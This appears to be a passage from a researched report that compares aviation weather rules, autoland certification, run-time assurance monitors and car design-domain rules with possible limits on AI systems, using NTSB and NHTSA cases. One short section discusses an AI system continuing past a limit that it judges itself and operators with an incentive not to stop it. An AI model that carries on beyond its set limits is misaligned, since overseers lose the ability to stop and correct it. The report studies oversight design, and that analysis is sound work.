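Simulators are poorly suited to studying the wish to get home, because the pilots in them have no real trip to finish. Nearly all the research relies on simulator results, but Udo-Imeh warns in *Dimensions of Pilot Experience and their Contribution to Adverse Weather Decision Making* that applying them to real flights is dangerous. Accident reports record stronger motives. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a January 2023 crash at Dawsonville, Georgia, describes a pilot without an instrument rating who wanted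 to fly home at night because he had an international flight to catch the next day. Airport staff advised him not to go and booked him a hotel room, but he took off anyway and was killed in the crash.

Passengers may add to the pressure to fly on. They are aboard more often in these accidents than in other general aviation accidents, although that alone does not show that they influenced the pilot.

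### A limit that arrives gradually

Both explanations are more convincing when the weather worsens slowly. Gradually thickening haze gives pilots no cue like the goggles in the Illinois experiment, and the view changes little from one minute to the next.

A rough calculation shows that a pilot who consistently overestimates visibility can turn back late when it falls gradually. Suppose the pilot overestimates it by 1.4 miles, like the average pilot who flew on in Wiegmann and Goh's experiment, and intends to turn back when it falls to 3 miles. If visibility drops suddenly from 5 miles to half a mile, the pilot judges it to be 1.9 miles and turns back at once. If it falls by a mile every ten minutes, the pilot turns back 14 minutes late, after flying another 28 nautical miles at 120 knots.

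Pilots can find reasons to continue. AOPA describes pilots who push ahead because they expect better weather on the other side, and who fly deeper into bad weather while they wait to come out of it. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a crash that killed three people at Mertzon, Texas, in November 2023 recounts how a pilot without an instrument rating spent six hours manoeuvring around bad weather after a fuel stop.

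A weather observer on the ground can check visibility against landmarks at known distances. A pilot has to pick out a landmark and estimate its distance while flying the aircraft. At 120 knots the aircraft covers 3 miles in 78 seconds, so the estimate soon applies to air the pilot has already flown through. Usually nobody else can correct the estimate.

### Calabasas, 26 January 2020

A Sikorsky S-76B helicopter crashed into a hillside at Calabasas, near Los Angeles, killing the pilot and eight passengers, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The NTSB's *Rapid Descent Into Terrain* (2021) gives the probable cause as the pilot's decision to continue under VFR into instrument conditions, where he became disoriented and lost control.

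The pilot had an instrument rating and about 8,577 hours of experience. He was chief pilot of the operator, Island Express Helicopters, and tested its other pilots. Seven months earlier he had passed a check that included recovering from accidental entry into cloud. However, only about 75 of his hours were on instruments, nearly all in simulated conditions. The helicopter was equipped for IFR and had an autopilot, but the operator had permission for VFR flights only. That restriction applied to 411 of the 476 US operators authorised to fly helicopters under the charter rules.

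Island Express set stricter limits than the law, requiring one nautical mile of visibility by day instead of half a mile. Its manual also barred pilots from flying into weather that "in their opinion" would deteriorate into instrument conditions.

Pilots filled in a risk form before flying, and managers had to review any flight that scored 45 or more. This pilot completed his form about two hours before take-off, and his flight scored 12. By the time he left, the reported visibility at Van Nuys, on his route, was 2.5 miles. An updated form would have added 17 points for the low visibility and the special VFR clearance he would need. The flight would still have counted as low-risk, but he would have had to call the director of operations and write down an alternative plan. The company had no written rule about when to update the form, and he did not update his.

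The director had checked the weather himself and thought the flight could go ahead safely. He did not discuss it with the pilot, whom he considered "more than capable of making his own decisions". The NTSB thinks he probably would not have cancelled the flight if the pilot had called.

Near Burbank, a controller kept the helicopter circling for about 11 minutes because of other traffic, then cleared it through on a different route than the pilot had requested. After passing Van Nuys, the pilot left controlled airspace. A controller warned him that he would probably soon lose radar and radio contact.

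He then followed a main road west over rising ground at about 140 knots. The NTSB later estimated that visibility beneath the cloud near the crash site was 1 to 1.5 miles, based on which hills were visible on nearby cameras. That was above the legal minimum and close to the company's own minimum. At 140 knots, it gave him 22 to 34 seconds to react to anything that came into view. He had been trained to slow down and then turn away or land. Another of the company's pilots said he would slow to 60 to 100 knots, depending on the conditions.

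About two seconds after entering cloud, the pilot told a controller he would climb above it. The cloud tops had been reported at 2,400 feet, about 1,000 feet above him. He climbed for 41 seconds, reached about 2,370 feet and began to descend in a steepening left turn. When the controller asked his intentions, he said he was climbing to 4,000 feet. He never declared an emergency. The NTSB suggests that he may not have wanted to admit to breaking the visual flight rules, and that he probably expected to be out of the cloud soon.

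The NTSB found no evidence that Island Express, the charter broker or the client had pressed the pilot to fly. The company had cancelled 150 flights because of weather in 2019, including one for this client. The NTSB concluded that the pilot had probably put pressure on himself. The client preferred him to other pilots, trusted him to fly his children and had become a friend. The pilot had no alternative plan, and his destination was only about 25 miles away, where the weather was good enough for VFR.

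The conclusions about the pilot's state of mind are inferences, because the helicopter had no cockpit recorder and the main evidence that he was biased towards continuing is that he continued. He may also have misjudged the cloud. Its base was probably indistinct that morning, and cloud often hung lower along that stretch of road than to the east. The flight could therefore be an example of either bias or misjudged weather.

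### What has been tried

The FAA recommends that pilots set personal minima, which are limits stricter than the legal ones, and practise go/no-go decisions for flights they do not intend to make. A pilot deciding at home does not face the pressures of a real trip. But the FAA offers no evidence that personal minima reduce accidents, and a pilot can abandon them in flight without anyone knowing.

Weather briefings don't always stop pilots from flying into bad weather either. More than a quarter of the pilots in the FAA's set had a documented briefing or clearly understood the weather they would meet, and AOPA found several who had telephoned for updates throughout the day. These cases don't show that briefings are useless, because nobody knows how many flights briefings prevented. Similarly, the number of instrument-rated pilots among the dead can't show how much the rating helps unless we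 also know how many hours rated pilots fly in such weather.

Recurrent training had not been enough for the Calabasas pilot. Pilots usually practise flying in cloud by going up in clear weather and wearing a device that blocks their view. This teaches them to fly by instruments but not to notice the weather getting worse. The NTSB saw a potential benefit in simulators and recommended them so that pilots could also practise deciding to turn back.

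Company procedures depend on someone checking that people follow them. Island Express had a manual for a full safety management system, a formal programme for finding and controlling risks, but used only parts of the system. No one reviewed the completed risk forms for patterns. In 2021, only 17 of 1,940 US charter operators had a safety management system that the FAA had accepted. A second pilot does not guarantee a safe decision either. In February 2024, a charter helicopter flew into instrument conditions at Halloran Springs, California, and all six people aboard died. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the accident mentions both a pilot and a safety pilot.

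The number of accidents has fallen, however, from an average of about 44 a year in Wiegmann and Goh's figures for 1990 to 1997 to 18 a year in the FAA's figures for 2014 to 2023. The two counts may use different definitions, and the amount of flying and the weather information available in the cockpit have also changed, so these figures don't show that any one remedy caused the fall. The share of accidents that were fatal was 75 per cent in the earlier period and more than 82 per cent in the later one.

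### Who else could hold the trigger?

On the day of the crash, the Calabasas pilot kept to the limits that other people were enforcing but broke one that nobody else could enforce. He waited outside Burbank until the controller cleared him, and he accepted a different route. The comparison is imperfect because the controllers were managing traffic, not deciding whether the weather was fit for him to fly in. He had also entered busy airspace without a clearance in 2015, but the FAA found out, counselled him and arranged closer checks on the company.

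The fourth premise of the proposal to copy the flight rules was that an AI system and its operators would obey the limit. The accident record suggests this is unsafe to assume when the system itself decides whether it has reached the limit. Even a system with no incentive to finish its task could overestimate how well it was sensing and unknowingly continue past the limit.

Giving someone else the power to stop the task helps only if they use it. The director at Island Express could have intervened, but he trusted the pilot's judgement. US airlines go further and make a dispatcher on the ground share responsibility with the captain for deciding whether a flight can go safely. The dispatcher has separate access to weather information and does not have to make the trip.

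A company running an AI agent is in much the same position as Island Express. It can stop the agent, but it also earns money when the agent finishes the job. An outside supervisor would lack that incentive but might know only what the company or the agent reported. The last controller to speak to the pilot at Calabasas assumed he was climbing through a gap in the clouds.

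## What rules does aviation apply when the machine is the pilot?

Airlines usually let the autopilot land the aircraft in the thickest fog. This is the reverse of the simplest proposal for AI, in which a machine works in clear conditions and hands control to a person when it can no longer sense its surroundings. An automatic landing system follows radio beams transmitted from beside the runway and measures its height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, and fog hardly affects either. The rules for these landings therefore cover equipment failure as well as poor visibility.

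Neither VFR nor IFR works as written for aircraft that fly themselves with no pilot aboard. Boeing and NASA have each proposed a third set of rules.

### Landing in fog

Category III approaches are the most demanding. Under the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018), they include landings with less than 1,000 feet of visibility along the runway. A VFR pilot needs about sixteen times that limit at most airports with a control tower.

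Instruments beside the runway, rather than pilots, measure this visibility by how much light the fog blocks or scatters. The result is the runway visual range (RVR), roughly the distance at which a pilot could make out the runway's lights or markings. An RVR of 600 means 600 feet. Separate readings cover the touchdown zone, the middle of the runway and the far end.

Measuring visibility avoids the overestimates made by the pilots in Wiegmann and Goh's study, but measurements can also be wrong. Each sensor samples only a short stretch of air, so in patchy fog its reading can be higher or lower than the visibility from the cockpit.

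The aircraft, the crew and the approach each have their own minimum runway visual range (RVR), and the highest of the three applies. A crew qualified to land at RVR 300 must use a limit of 600 if the aircraft is approved only down to 600.

Pilots may fly a Category III approach by hand with an approved guidance display. But if an automatic system is the primary means of control, it must be able to land without their help. The pilots must still be able to step in, for instance if they see that the aircraft will miss the touchdown zone.

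### What the crew does when a component fails

A **fail-passive** landing system may stop working after a single failure, but it leaves the aircraft steady and on course for the pilot to take over. A **fail-operational** system can lose any single component and still complete the landing. One common design has three autopilots, so two remain to check each other after one fails.

The height that governs the crew's decisions depends on the kind of system. A fail-passive system uses a decision height, by which the pilot must have seen enough of the runway to confirm that the aircraft will touch down in the right place. A fail-operational system usually uses an alert height, at which the response to a failure changes. The airline chooses an alert height of 200 feet or less, and the FAA approves it.

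| | Fail-passive | Fail-operational |
|---|---|---|
| Governing height | Decision height, normally at least 50 ft | Alert height, at most 200 ft |
| View needed to touch down | Enough to confirm the touchdown point | None |
| Failure above that height | Climb away, or continue only to the higher minima of a less demanding approach | Climb away |
| Failure below that height | Climb away, unless the pilot judges landing safer | May land on the remaining components |
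| Lowest RVR at touchdown | 600 | 300 |

On a normal glide path at 140 knots, an airliner descends the last 200 feet in about 16 seconds and the last 50 in about 4. If a component fails above the alert height, the crew must abandon the approach because the system no longer has a spare, even though it could probably still land. If a component fails below the alert height, the crew may continue but does not have to, because the remaining components should be able to finish the landing. At any height, the aircraft must still be able to climb away safely after any failure that the manufacturer has not shown to be extremely improbable.

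If a failure occurs during the approach, the crew may not downgrade the system to fail-passive and continue to the fail-passive minima. The FAA allows that downgrade only before the approach begins. Deciding this in advance leaves less room for the plan continuation errors that kill VFR pilots.

*CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, allows a fail-passive system to lose automatic control below the decision height in no more than one in a thousand approaches. For a fail-operational system, total loss below the alert height must be "extremely remote", which certification engineers usually take to mean a probability of at most about one in ten million per flight hour.

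A manufacturer can check the first figure with test flights. About 3,000 approaches without a loss would give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. By the same arithmetic, checking the second would take about 30 million flight hours, so EASA instead accepts an analysis of the design, supported where necessary by simulation and flight tests. This analysis requires knowing how each part can fail, which engineers seldom know about a machine-learning model.

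Reliability also determines how much the crew needs to see. With a fully fail-operational system, the crew needs no outside view to land or to slow down on the runway. The FAA still requires a runway visual range (RVR) of 300 feet, mainly because the crew has to see well enough to taxi off the runway.

Automatic landing depends on a prepared runway, and a fault in the ground equipment can end an approach just as a fault in the aircraft can. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation—Report 2* (2024) traces the rules for low-visibility approaches through a federal regulation, the pilots' manual, the controllers' handbook and a design standard. The handbook prescribes the exact words of a clearance. The design standard defines the airspace that must be kept clear of terrain and other traffic, with a normal descent angle of 3 degrees. An aircraft that needs a steeper path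 may require a special study, and approval is not guaranteed. Automatic landing is therefore a good precedent for trusting a machine with one short task along a surveyed path, but a much weaker one for trusting a machine that chooses its own route.

### Why an aircraft without a pilot fits neither set of rules

VFR requires someone to look out for other aircraft, and IFR requires someone to talk to a controller and accept clearances. Wing, Lacher and colleagues point out in the NASA paper *Digital Flight* (2022) that an aircraft flying itself can do neither in the way the rules require. IFR could be adapted for a remote pilot with much the same abilities and duties as one on board, but they consider it unsuitable for an aircraft whose human supervisor can only give general guidance.

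The FAA's rules for small drones avoid the problem by requiring the remote pilot to keep the drone in sight from the ground. This preserves visual flight but limits the drone to the distance a person can see. Aviation Week's *Waypoint* describes the FAA's rule for flights beyond that distance as still upcoming.

Limited capacity is another reason for new rules. Under IFR, controllers in busy areas around airports generally keep aircraft 3 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and one controller's sector usually holds no more than one or two dozen aircraft. Air-taxi companies hope to fly hundreds of aircraft over a single region at once. Their battery-powered aircraft also cannot carry extra fuel in case a controller makes them wait.

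Aviation already has some systems with no human backup. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1* (Lacher, Wing and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. The remote pilot of a Global Hawk, a large military drone, can send it new waypoints or headings but cannot move its control surfaces directly. On most modern jet engines, a computer controls the fuel flow with no manual override, and if the computer fails, so does the engine. Under both VFR and IFR, however, people still make all the final decisions about keeping aircraft apart.

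### Two proposals for a third set of rules

NASA's proposal is called Digital Flight. An aircraft's operator, meaning the company or person responsible for the flight, would use automated systems to keep it clear of other traffic in any visibility, without relying on a pilot's eyes or a controller's instructions. Wing and colleagues list four essential elements:

- a digital model of the surroundings, kept current by data links;
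- shared information about other traffic;
- common rules of behaviour built into every aircraft's software; and
- automation that finds and resolves conflicts between flight paths.

Operators would first have to qualify, as pilots do for an instrument rating, by meeting requirements for equipment, training and recent practice that regulators have not yet set.

Lacher and colleagues consider regulatory approval a key obstacle, because no pilot or controller would be standing by to take over. Human backup can also fail, as it did on Air France 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control of a flyable aircraft. Lacher and colleagues argue that an operator can delegate the authority to act to a machine, but that people or organisations must remain clearly accountable for the result. For Digital Flight, that would mainly be the operator, who would answer to the regulator.

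NASA has also outlined a measure called Required Conflict Management Performance, under which the minimum distance an aircraft must keep from others would shrink as its operator's system performs better. VFR minima, by contrast, require the same visibility for a novice and an expert. NASA's approach seems closer to what AI requires, since two models can differ greatly in ability on the same task, but it would also give operators a strong reason to make their systems look good in tests.

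The industry's version is Automated Flight Rules, set out by a Boeing team in Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Conduct of Flight under Automated Flight Rules* (2025), which is marked as a final draft. It would require five things of every flight:

1. Navigation precise and dependable enough for the route, which with satellites means checking that the signals are sound.
2. Surveillance that picks up other traffic, including aircraft that do not broadcast their position.
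3. Sharing of short-term intentions, such as a coming change of height.
4. Equipment that detects hazards in flight and steers around them.
5. Monitoring that the aircraft is doing what it said it would.

The proposal sets no weather minimum in any class of airspace. Busy routes could have their own airspace, provisionally called Class X, where an automated traffic service would authorise flights and keep them apart. Elsewhere the new aircraft would mix with existing traffic, and nobody flying under VFR or IFR would need new equipment.

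Boeing's proposal would weaken a guarantee that IFR pilots have now. In Class E airspace, which covers much of the country, only IFR flights may normally enter cloud, and controllers keep them apart. Under the proposal, an automated aircraft could enter the same cloud without a clearance or radio contact. The IFR pilot could not see it and the controller would not be separating the two, so avoiding a collision would depend on the automated aircraft's equipment. The proposal assigns that duty to the equipment but gives no separation distances and no required failure rate. EASA's landing rules are far more specific, though they cover a much simpler task.

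The concept is also unclear about what a self-flying aircraft would fall back on. It says that every automated flight will be able to switch to VFR or IFR, for instance when it enters an area that does not support the new rules. An aircraft with a pilot aboard could do so, but a self-flying aircraft would need a person able to take on the pilot's duties. Part of the case for a third set of rules is that such an aircraft cannot comply with VFR or IFR by itself. More usefully, the concept calls for plans agreed in advance for events such as a lost control link, much like the radio-failure procedure under IFR.

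The companies behind the proposal would profit from it. SkyGrid's *Enabling Scalable Urban Air Mobility Through Automated Flight Rules* (2026) credits the concept to Boeing, SkyGrid and Wisk. Wisk is developing a pilotless air taxi, and SkyGrid develops the kind of automated traffic services that Class X would make compulsory. Archer Aviation, another air-taxi company, is buying Wisk, SkyGrid and the drone maker Insitu from Boeing for about $1 billion. AirPro News' *Archer Aviation Clears Antitrust Review for Boeing Acquisition* (2026) reports that the purchase had passed antitrust review by September 2026 and was due to close by year's end.

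None of this makes the concept wrong, and NASA, which has no product to sell, proposed a similar one. Pilots also have an interest, and they see the risk differently. The Air Line Pilots Association, a North American union, opposes flying airliners with fewer than two pilots, while both proposals would allow aircraft with no pilots.

Demonstrations so far have kept people involved. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports a simulation in which one person supervised three aircraft on IFR routes around San Francisco Bay. In September 2026, a Joby Aviation aircraft flew 3,199 miles autonomously from California to North Carolina with a safety pilot aboard who never touched the controls, according to *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (AirPro News, 2026). One uneventful flight shows that the system can handle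 ordinary conditions but gives little evidence about rare failures. The FAA approved no electric air taxi design in 2026, according to *The year in eVTOLs* (AIN, 2026).

### A simple monitor for a complex system

Both proposals depend on software that may be too complex to test exhaustively. Run-time assurance is one way to use such software safely. It limits what the software can do without requiring proof that the software works. The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. ASTM International later adapted it for aircraft in its standard F3269.

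The system has a complex controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. It works as follows:

1. Engineers define a limit that the aircraft must never cross, such as a minimum height or the edge of a permitted area.
2. They build a backup controller that can do very little, such as climb or stop, but is simple enough to verify thoroughly.
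3. In normal operation, the complex controller flies the aircraft.
4. Many times a second, the monitor takes the aircraft's position and speed from trusted sensors and calculates whether the backup could still keep it within the limit if the complex controller stayed in charge a moment longer.
5. If the answer is no, the monitor switches to the backup.
6. The complex controller may get control back once the aircraft is well inside the limit. The extra margin prevents rapid switching back and forth.

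The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit, and how early depends on what the backup controller can do. Suppose a drone is flying towards a boundary at speed *v*, takes time *t* to switch controllers and then brakes at a rate *a*. It needs *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with half a second to switch and braking at 4 metres per second squared, it travels 10 metres while switching and 50 while braking, for a total of 60. At 30 metres per second, it needs about 128 metres.

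The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, in which the human pilot is the untrusted controller. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot. A pilot in a graveyard spiral pulls up without leveling the wings first.

Run-time assurance comes close to meeting the second and third premises of the proposal to copy the flight rules, which are that something can detect when a system is leaving its safe conditions and that a safe exit exists. It also makes the fourth easier to meet, because it does not rely on the complex controller to obey. But it requires a measurable limit, reliable sensors for the monitor, and a backup action that is always safe. Engineers can easily set a measurable limit on an aircraft's distance from the ground, but usually not on the quality of a decision, and an aircraft can stay inside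 every limit while its controller makes poor choices.

### Defining a domain by its data

A machine-learning component's behaviour depends partly on the examples it learned from, so weather and location alone can't describe where it will work. EASA's draft guidance therefore separates two concepts that carmakers combine under the term "operational design domain" (ODD). According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system must work and "operational design domain" for those of the machine-learning component.

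The second description must be more detailed, giving the range of each input and how often different values occur, so that developers can check whether their training data match. For instance, a camera system's training data might include examples at every visibility from 300 feet to 10 miles but only a few in fog, a shortage that the range alone would not show.

In 2023, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues showed in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* how such a domain can go wrong even when its boundaries look precise. They imagine a take-off component whose domain is defined by altitude and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The component must handle altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, and speeds up to Mach 0.4. Because the developers have too little data from below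 sea level, they limit the model itself to sea level and above. Other software in the component must then intercept inputs from lower altitudes before they reach the model.

Some errors are fairly easy to detect. For example, if a heavy cargo aircraft exceeds Mach 0.4 on take-off, a monitor can flag the speed as out of range. The developers can then decide whether to exclude cargo aircraft or collect more data and widen the domain.

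Other errors produce inputs that look normal. If a scaling mistake turns a reading of 20,000 feet into 2,000, an altitude outside the domain appears to be inside it, and a range check will accept it. Comparing the reading with one from a different kind of sensor might reveal the mistake, as a gyroscope can reveal a disoriented pilot's error.

The hardest case is when the developers have left something out of the description. In the example, they recorded speed and altitude but not air temperature. An aircraft at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet appears to be well inside the domain, yet the model responds as if the aircraft were flying at Mach 0.225. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs "novelty" data and warn that they "may not be detectable through operational monitoring". If the developers had known to measure temperature, they would have included it in the description.

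This is a serious problem for any rule that tells a system to stop when it leaves its domain, because the system's own measurements still place it inside. A monitor on the output can detect an answer implausible enough to fall outside a permitted range, and the system can then switch to a backup, but the monitor will miss wrong answers that are plausible. The main defence is to search for missing factors before the system enters service and to keep revising the domain as experience reveals more.

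Werner and colleagues applied their own method to an aircraft collision-avoidance system and defined its domain in more detail than earlier attempts had. More detail should make gaps easier to find, but it does not show that none remain. EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but the agency has not yet extended it to systems that make and carry out decisions on their own.

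Collision avoidance is also an unusually favourable case because engineers can check the neural network's answers against a table calculated beforehand, which most uses of machine learning don't have. The original system looks up its advice in this table, and engineers want a network only because the table takes up too much memory for existing certified aircraft computers. They can add a conventional safeguard where the network and the table disagree.

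## Do automated cars notice when they can no longer see?

Automated cars do not dependably notice when they can no longer see, judging by one system that US regulators have examined. In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported on nine crashes of Tesla cars that were running Full Self-Driving software in glare, fog, dust or similar conditions. In the crashes it reviewed, the software had failed to detect the reduced visibility or had warned the driver only just before impact.

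Cars are a harder test of the flight-rules idea than automatic landing. An airliner landing in fog follows radio beams to a prepared runway, whereas an automated car has to find the road and everyone on it mostly with its own sensors. Carmakers define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work, but this doesn't ensure that a car can detect when it has left that domain. People outside the car have set some of the firmest limits so far.

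### Writing down the domain

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sets out the three headings that a British specification requires. The international standard, ISO 34503, uses the same three.

| Heading | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that do not move, such as roads, junctions, tunnels and road works | Lanes at least 3.7 metres wide; no cobbles |
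| Environmental conditions | Weather, fog, dust, smoke, light, and radio and satellite links | Wind up to 15 metres per second; rain up to 10 mm an hour |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic, pedestrians, animals, and the automated vehicle's own speed | Pedestrians, cyclists and animals allowed |

The wind and rain limits come from a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, which also allowed light or moderate snow and driving at night. They resemble VFR minima, which mostly concern how far the pilot can see, but are harder to apply because someone has to measure the weather itself where the car is. Rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so a car may meet a much heavier burst than the average for the area. Khastgir grades snow by how far a person can see through it, from more than a kilometre in light snow to less than 500 metres in heavy snow. A car would need to estimate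 how far a person could see, and the experiments with pilots suggest that people estimate this badly themselves.

The specification measures fog by its meteorological optical range, the distance over which the air absorbs or scatters all but 5 per cent of a beam of light. If that range is *M*, the share of light that gets through a distance *d* is 0.05 to the power *d*/*M*. In fog with a range of 100 metres, 22 per cent of the light from a car 50 metres ahead gets through, but only a quarter of 1 per cent from one 200 metres ahead. This measure describes a camera's difficulty fairly well, but Khastgir notes that "visibility" applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. Radar waves are thousands of times longer than light waves and pass through most fog, so a limit in metres of visibility would be needlessly strict for a radar.

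A car can slow down when visibility falls, unlike an aircraft in cloud. Khastgir gives the example of a system that may drive at 70 mph in the dry but only 40 mph in rain, and a developer could set speed limits for visibility in the same way. Suppose a car takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If it can see 100 metres ahead, it can stop in time from 60 mph. At 50 metres it can do so from 40 mph, and at 25 metres from about 26 mph. The car's maximum speed could therefore depend on how far it can see, but only if it judges that distance correctly. A car that can see 50 metres but drives at 60 mph, as if it could see 100, would hit a stationary vehicle at about 50 mph.

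The specification requires the system to monitor itself and its surroundings as it drives, but does not detail how. If conditions are about to fall outside the domain, the system may stop, continue in a reduced mode or ask a person to take over.

A developer who describes a domain in a general term must handle everything the term covers, including things the developer never mentioned. A domain that allows rain without setting a limit would include a cloudburst of more than 100 mm an hour.

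### What the UN rules require at the boundary

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules take two legal forms with the same technical requirements. Countries can write one, the Global Technical Regulation, into their own law. The other, UN Regulation 185, lets participating countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

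Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) described it as a draft that will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object. The six months end in late January 2027.

Both sets of rules cover systems that do all the driving within their ODD, but not driver assistance, which a person has to supervise throughout. According to UN Regulation 171, only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because only it can manage "all driving situations reasonably expected" within its ODD. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is driver assistance, so Regulation 185 would not apply to it.

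The new rules require manufacturers to show that they have tested the system at the edges of its operational design domain (ODD). *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, from the testing-software company Foretellix, quotes the main clauses of Regulation 185. Manufacturers must explain how their choice of test situations gives "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they used to decide what was reasonable. The tests must include conditions at and beyond the boundary, and situations where the system has to begin a fallback.

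A manufacturer therefore proposes its own standard, and an assessor judges whether it is good enough. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the company's safety management, its reports on vehicles in use and its safety case, according to a session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A safety case is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. EASA's rules for automatic landing, by contrast, specify how often a fail-passive system may lose control near the ground.

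After an ODD exit, a feature that relies on a person must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If the person does not respond, the feature must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition. A feature that does not rely on a person must reach that condition by itself. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the official guidance, specifies that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place and obey the traffic rules.

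The vehicle may not manage to stop somewhere safe. According to another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how or where. Normally it would be stationary with the parking brake on, perhaps in a parking space, on the shoulder or in its lane. These places are not equally safe. If a car stops in a motorway lane because of fog, other drivers may not see it in time. SAE's *ADS* (2026) interprets the regulation as requiring manufacturers to report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place.

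Governments were still working on these points in autumn 2026. Documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include a British paper on open questions about ODD exits, such as what a feature with no fallback user should record afterwards. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road-safety group proposed that a vehicle should go straight to a mitigated risk condition if too little time remains for a handover. Japan asked for work on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. These systems may be harder to supervise because a separate monitor cannot easily check what the model has perceived before the model acts.

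China's mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, is more specific about what a level 3 system must do if the person fails to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car must be able to change lanes while stopping, which makes it less likely to stop in traffic.

### Who draws the line?

VFR minima are public and the same for everyone, whereas the UN rules set a common standard of driving but no common operational design domain (ODD). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver inside its ODD, but the manufacturer describes the ODD. Two automated cars on the same foggy road could therefore have different limits, and the people driving near them would have no way of knowing what those limits are.

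Cars carry different sensors, so a single visibility limit would be too strict for some and too lax for others. It would also give companies less reason to improve their sensors. Khastgir, who wrote the British specification, welcomed the UN rules as "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

A narrow ODD makes the safety standard easier for the manufacturer to meet, since the system has to match a human driver only inside it, but a wide one makes the car easier to sell. A narrow ODD is of little use if the car cannot tell when it has left it. How easily the car can tell depends partly on whether the manufacturer chooses conditions that are easy to measure. For instance, a car can use satellite positioning to check whether it has crossed a map boundary far more easily than it can check for "moderate snow".

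The buyer could set limits as well as the manufacturer. Khastgir suggests that a city council buying an automated bus service could define its own ODD in the contract. The council could then insist on conditions it can check itself, such as the wind speed at a nearby weather station.

In aviation, the closest equivalent to an ODD may be the minima for landing in fog, which also vary with the aircraft. But the regulator approves the minima, and instruments beside the runway measure the visibility. Roads usually have no such instruments, so an automated car has to judge whether it is within its limits partly with the sensors that the fog is obscuring.

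### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla in October 2024 after four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) records that in each crash, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving engaged had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

Full Self-Driving steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it constantly. It relies on cameras alone. As Tesla phased out radar, starting in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor. NHTSA suspects that this system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

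NHTSA closed the first stage, PE24031, on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the nine crashes NHTSA had identified by then. The software either did not detect the common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA also found crashes in which the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

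Degraded sensing can be harder to recognise when it makes the software miss a vehicle. If glare hides a car, the software may register an empty road, which is a normal thing to see. Disoriented pilots get no warning for much the same reason. A detector of degraded sensing has to pick up some other sign, such as washed-out areas of the picture or lane markings that vanish too soon.

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began working on an update to the detector the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

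On the day it closed the first stage, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. In its notice, NHTSA raised the estimated number of vehicles from 2.4 million to 3.2 million, extended its concern to the updated detector as well as the original, and added six recent incidents for analysis. The investigation was still open in October 2026.

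Nobody can calculate the detector's failure rate from these nine crashes, or compare it with that of unaided drivers, because the number of times it worked and the distance the cars drove in fog or glare are unknown. NHTSA also believes such crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told it that limits in its data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently. The crashes do show that the detector can miss ordinary conditions, so it is a poor safeguard on its own.

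Glare and fog also affect human eyes, so the supervising driver, who was supposed to be another safeguard, may lose sight of the road at the same moment as the cameras. A warning is little use unless it comes early enough for the driver to slow down.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

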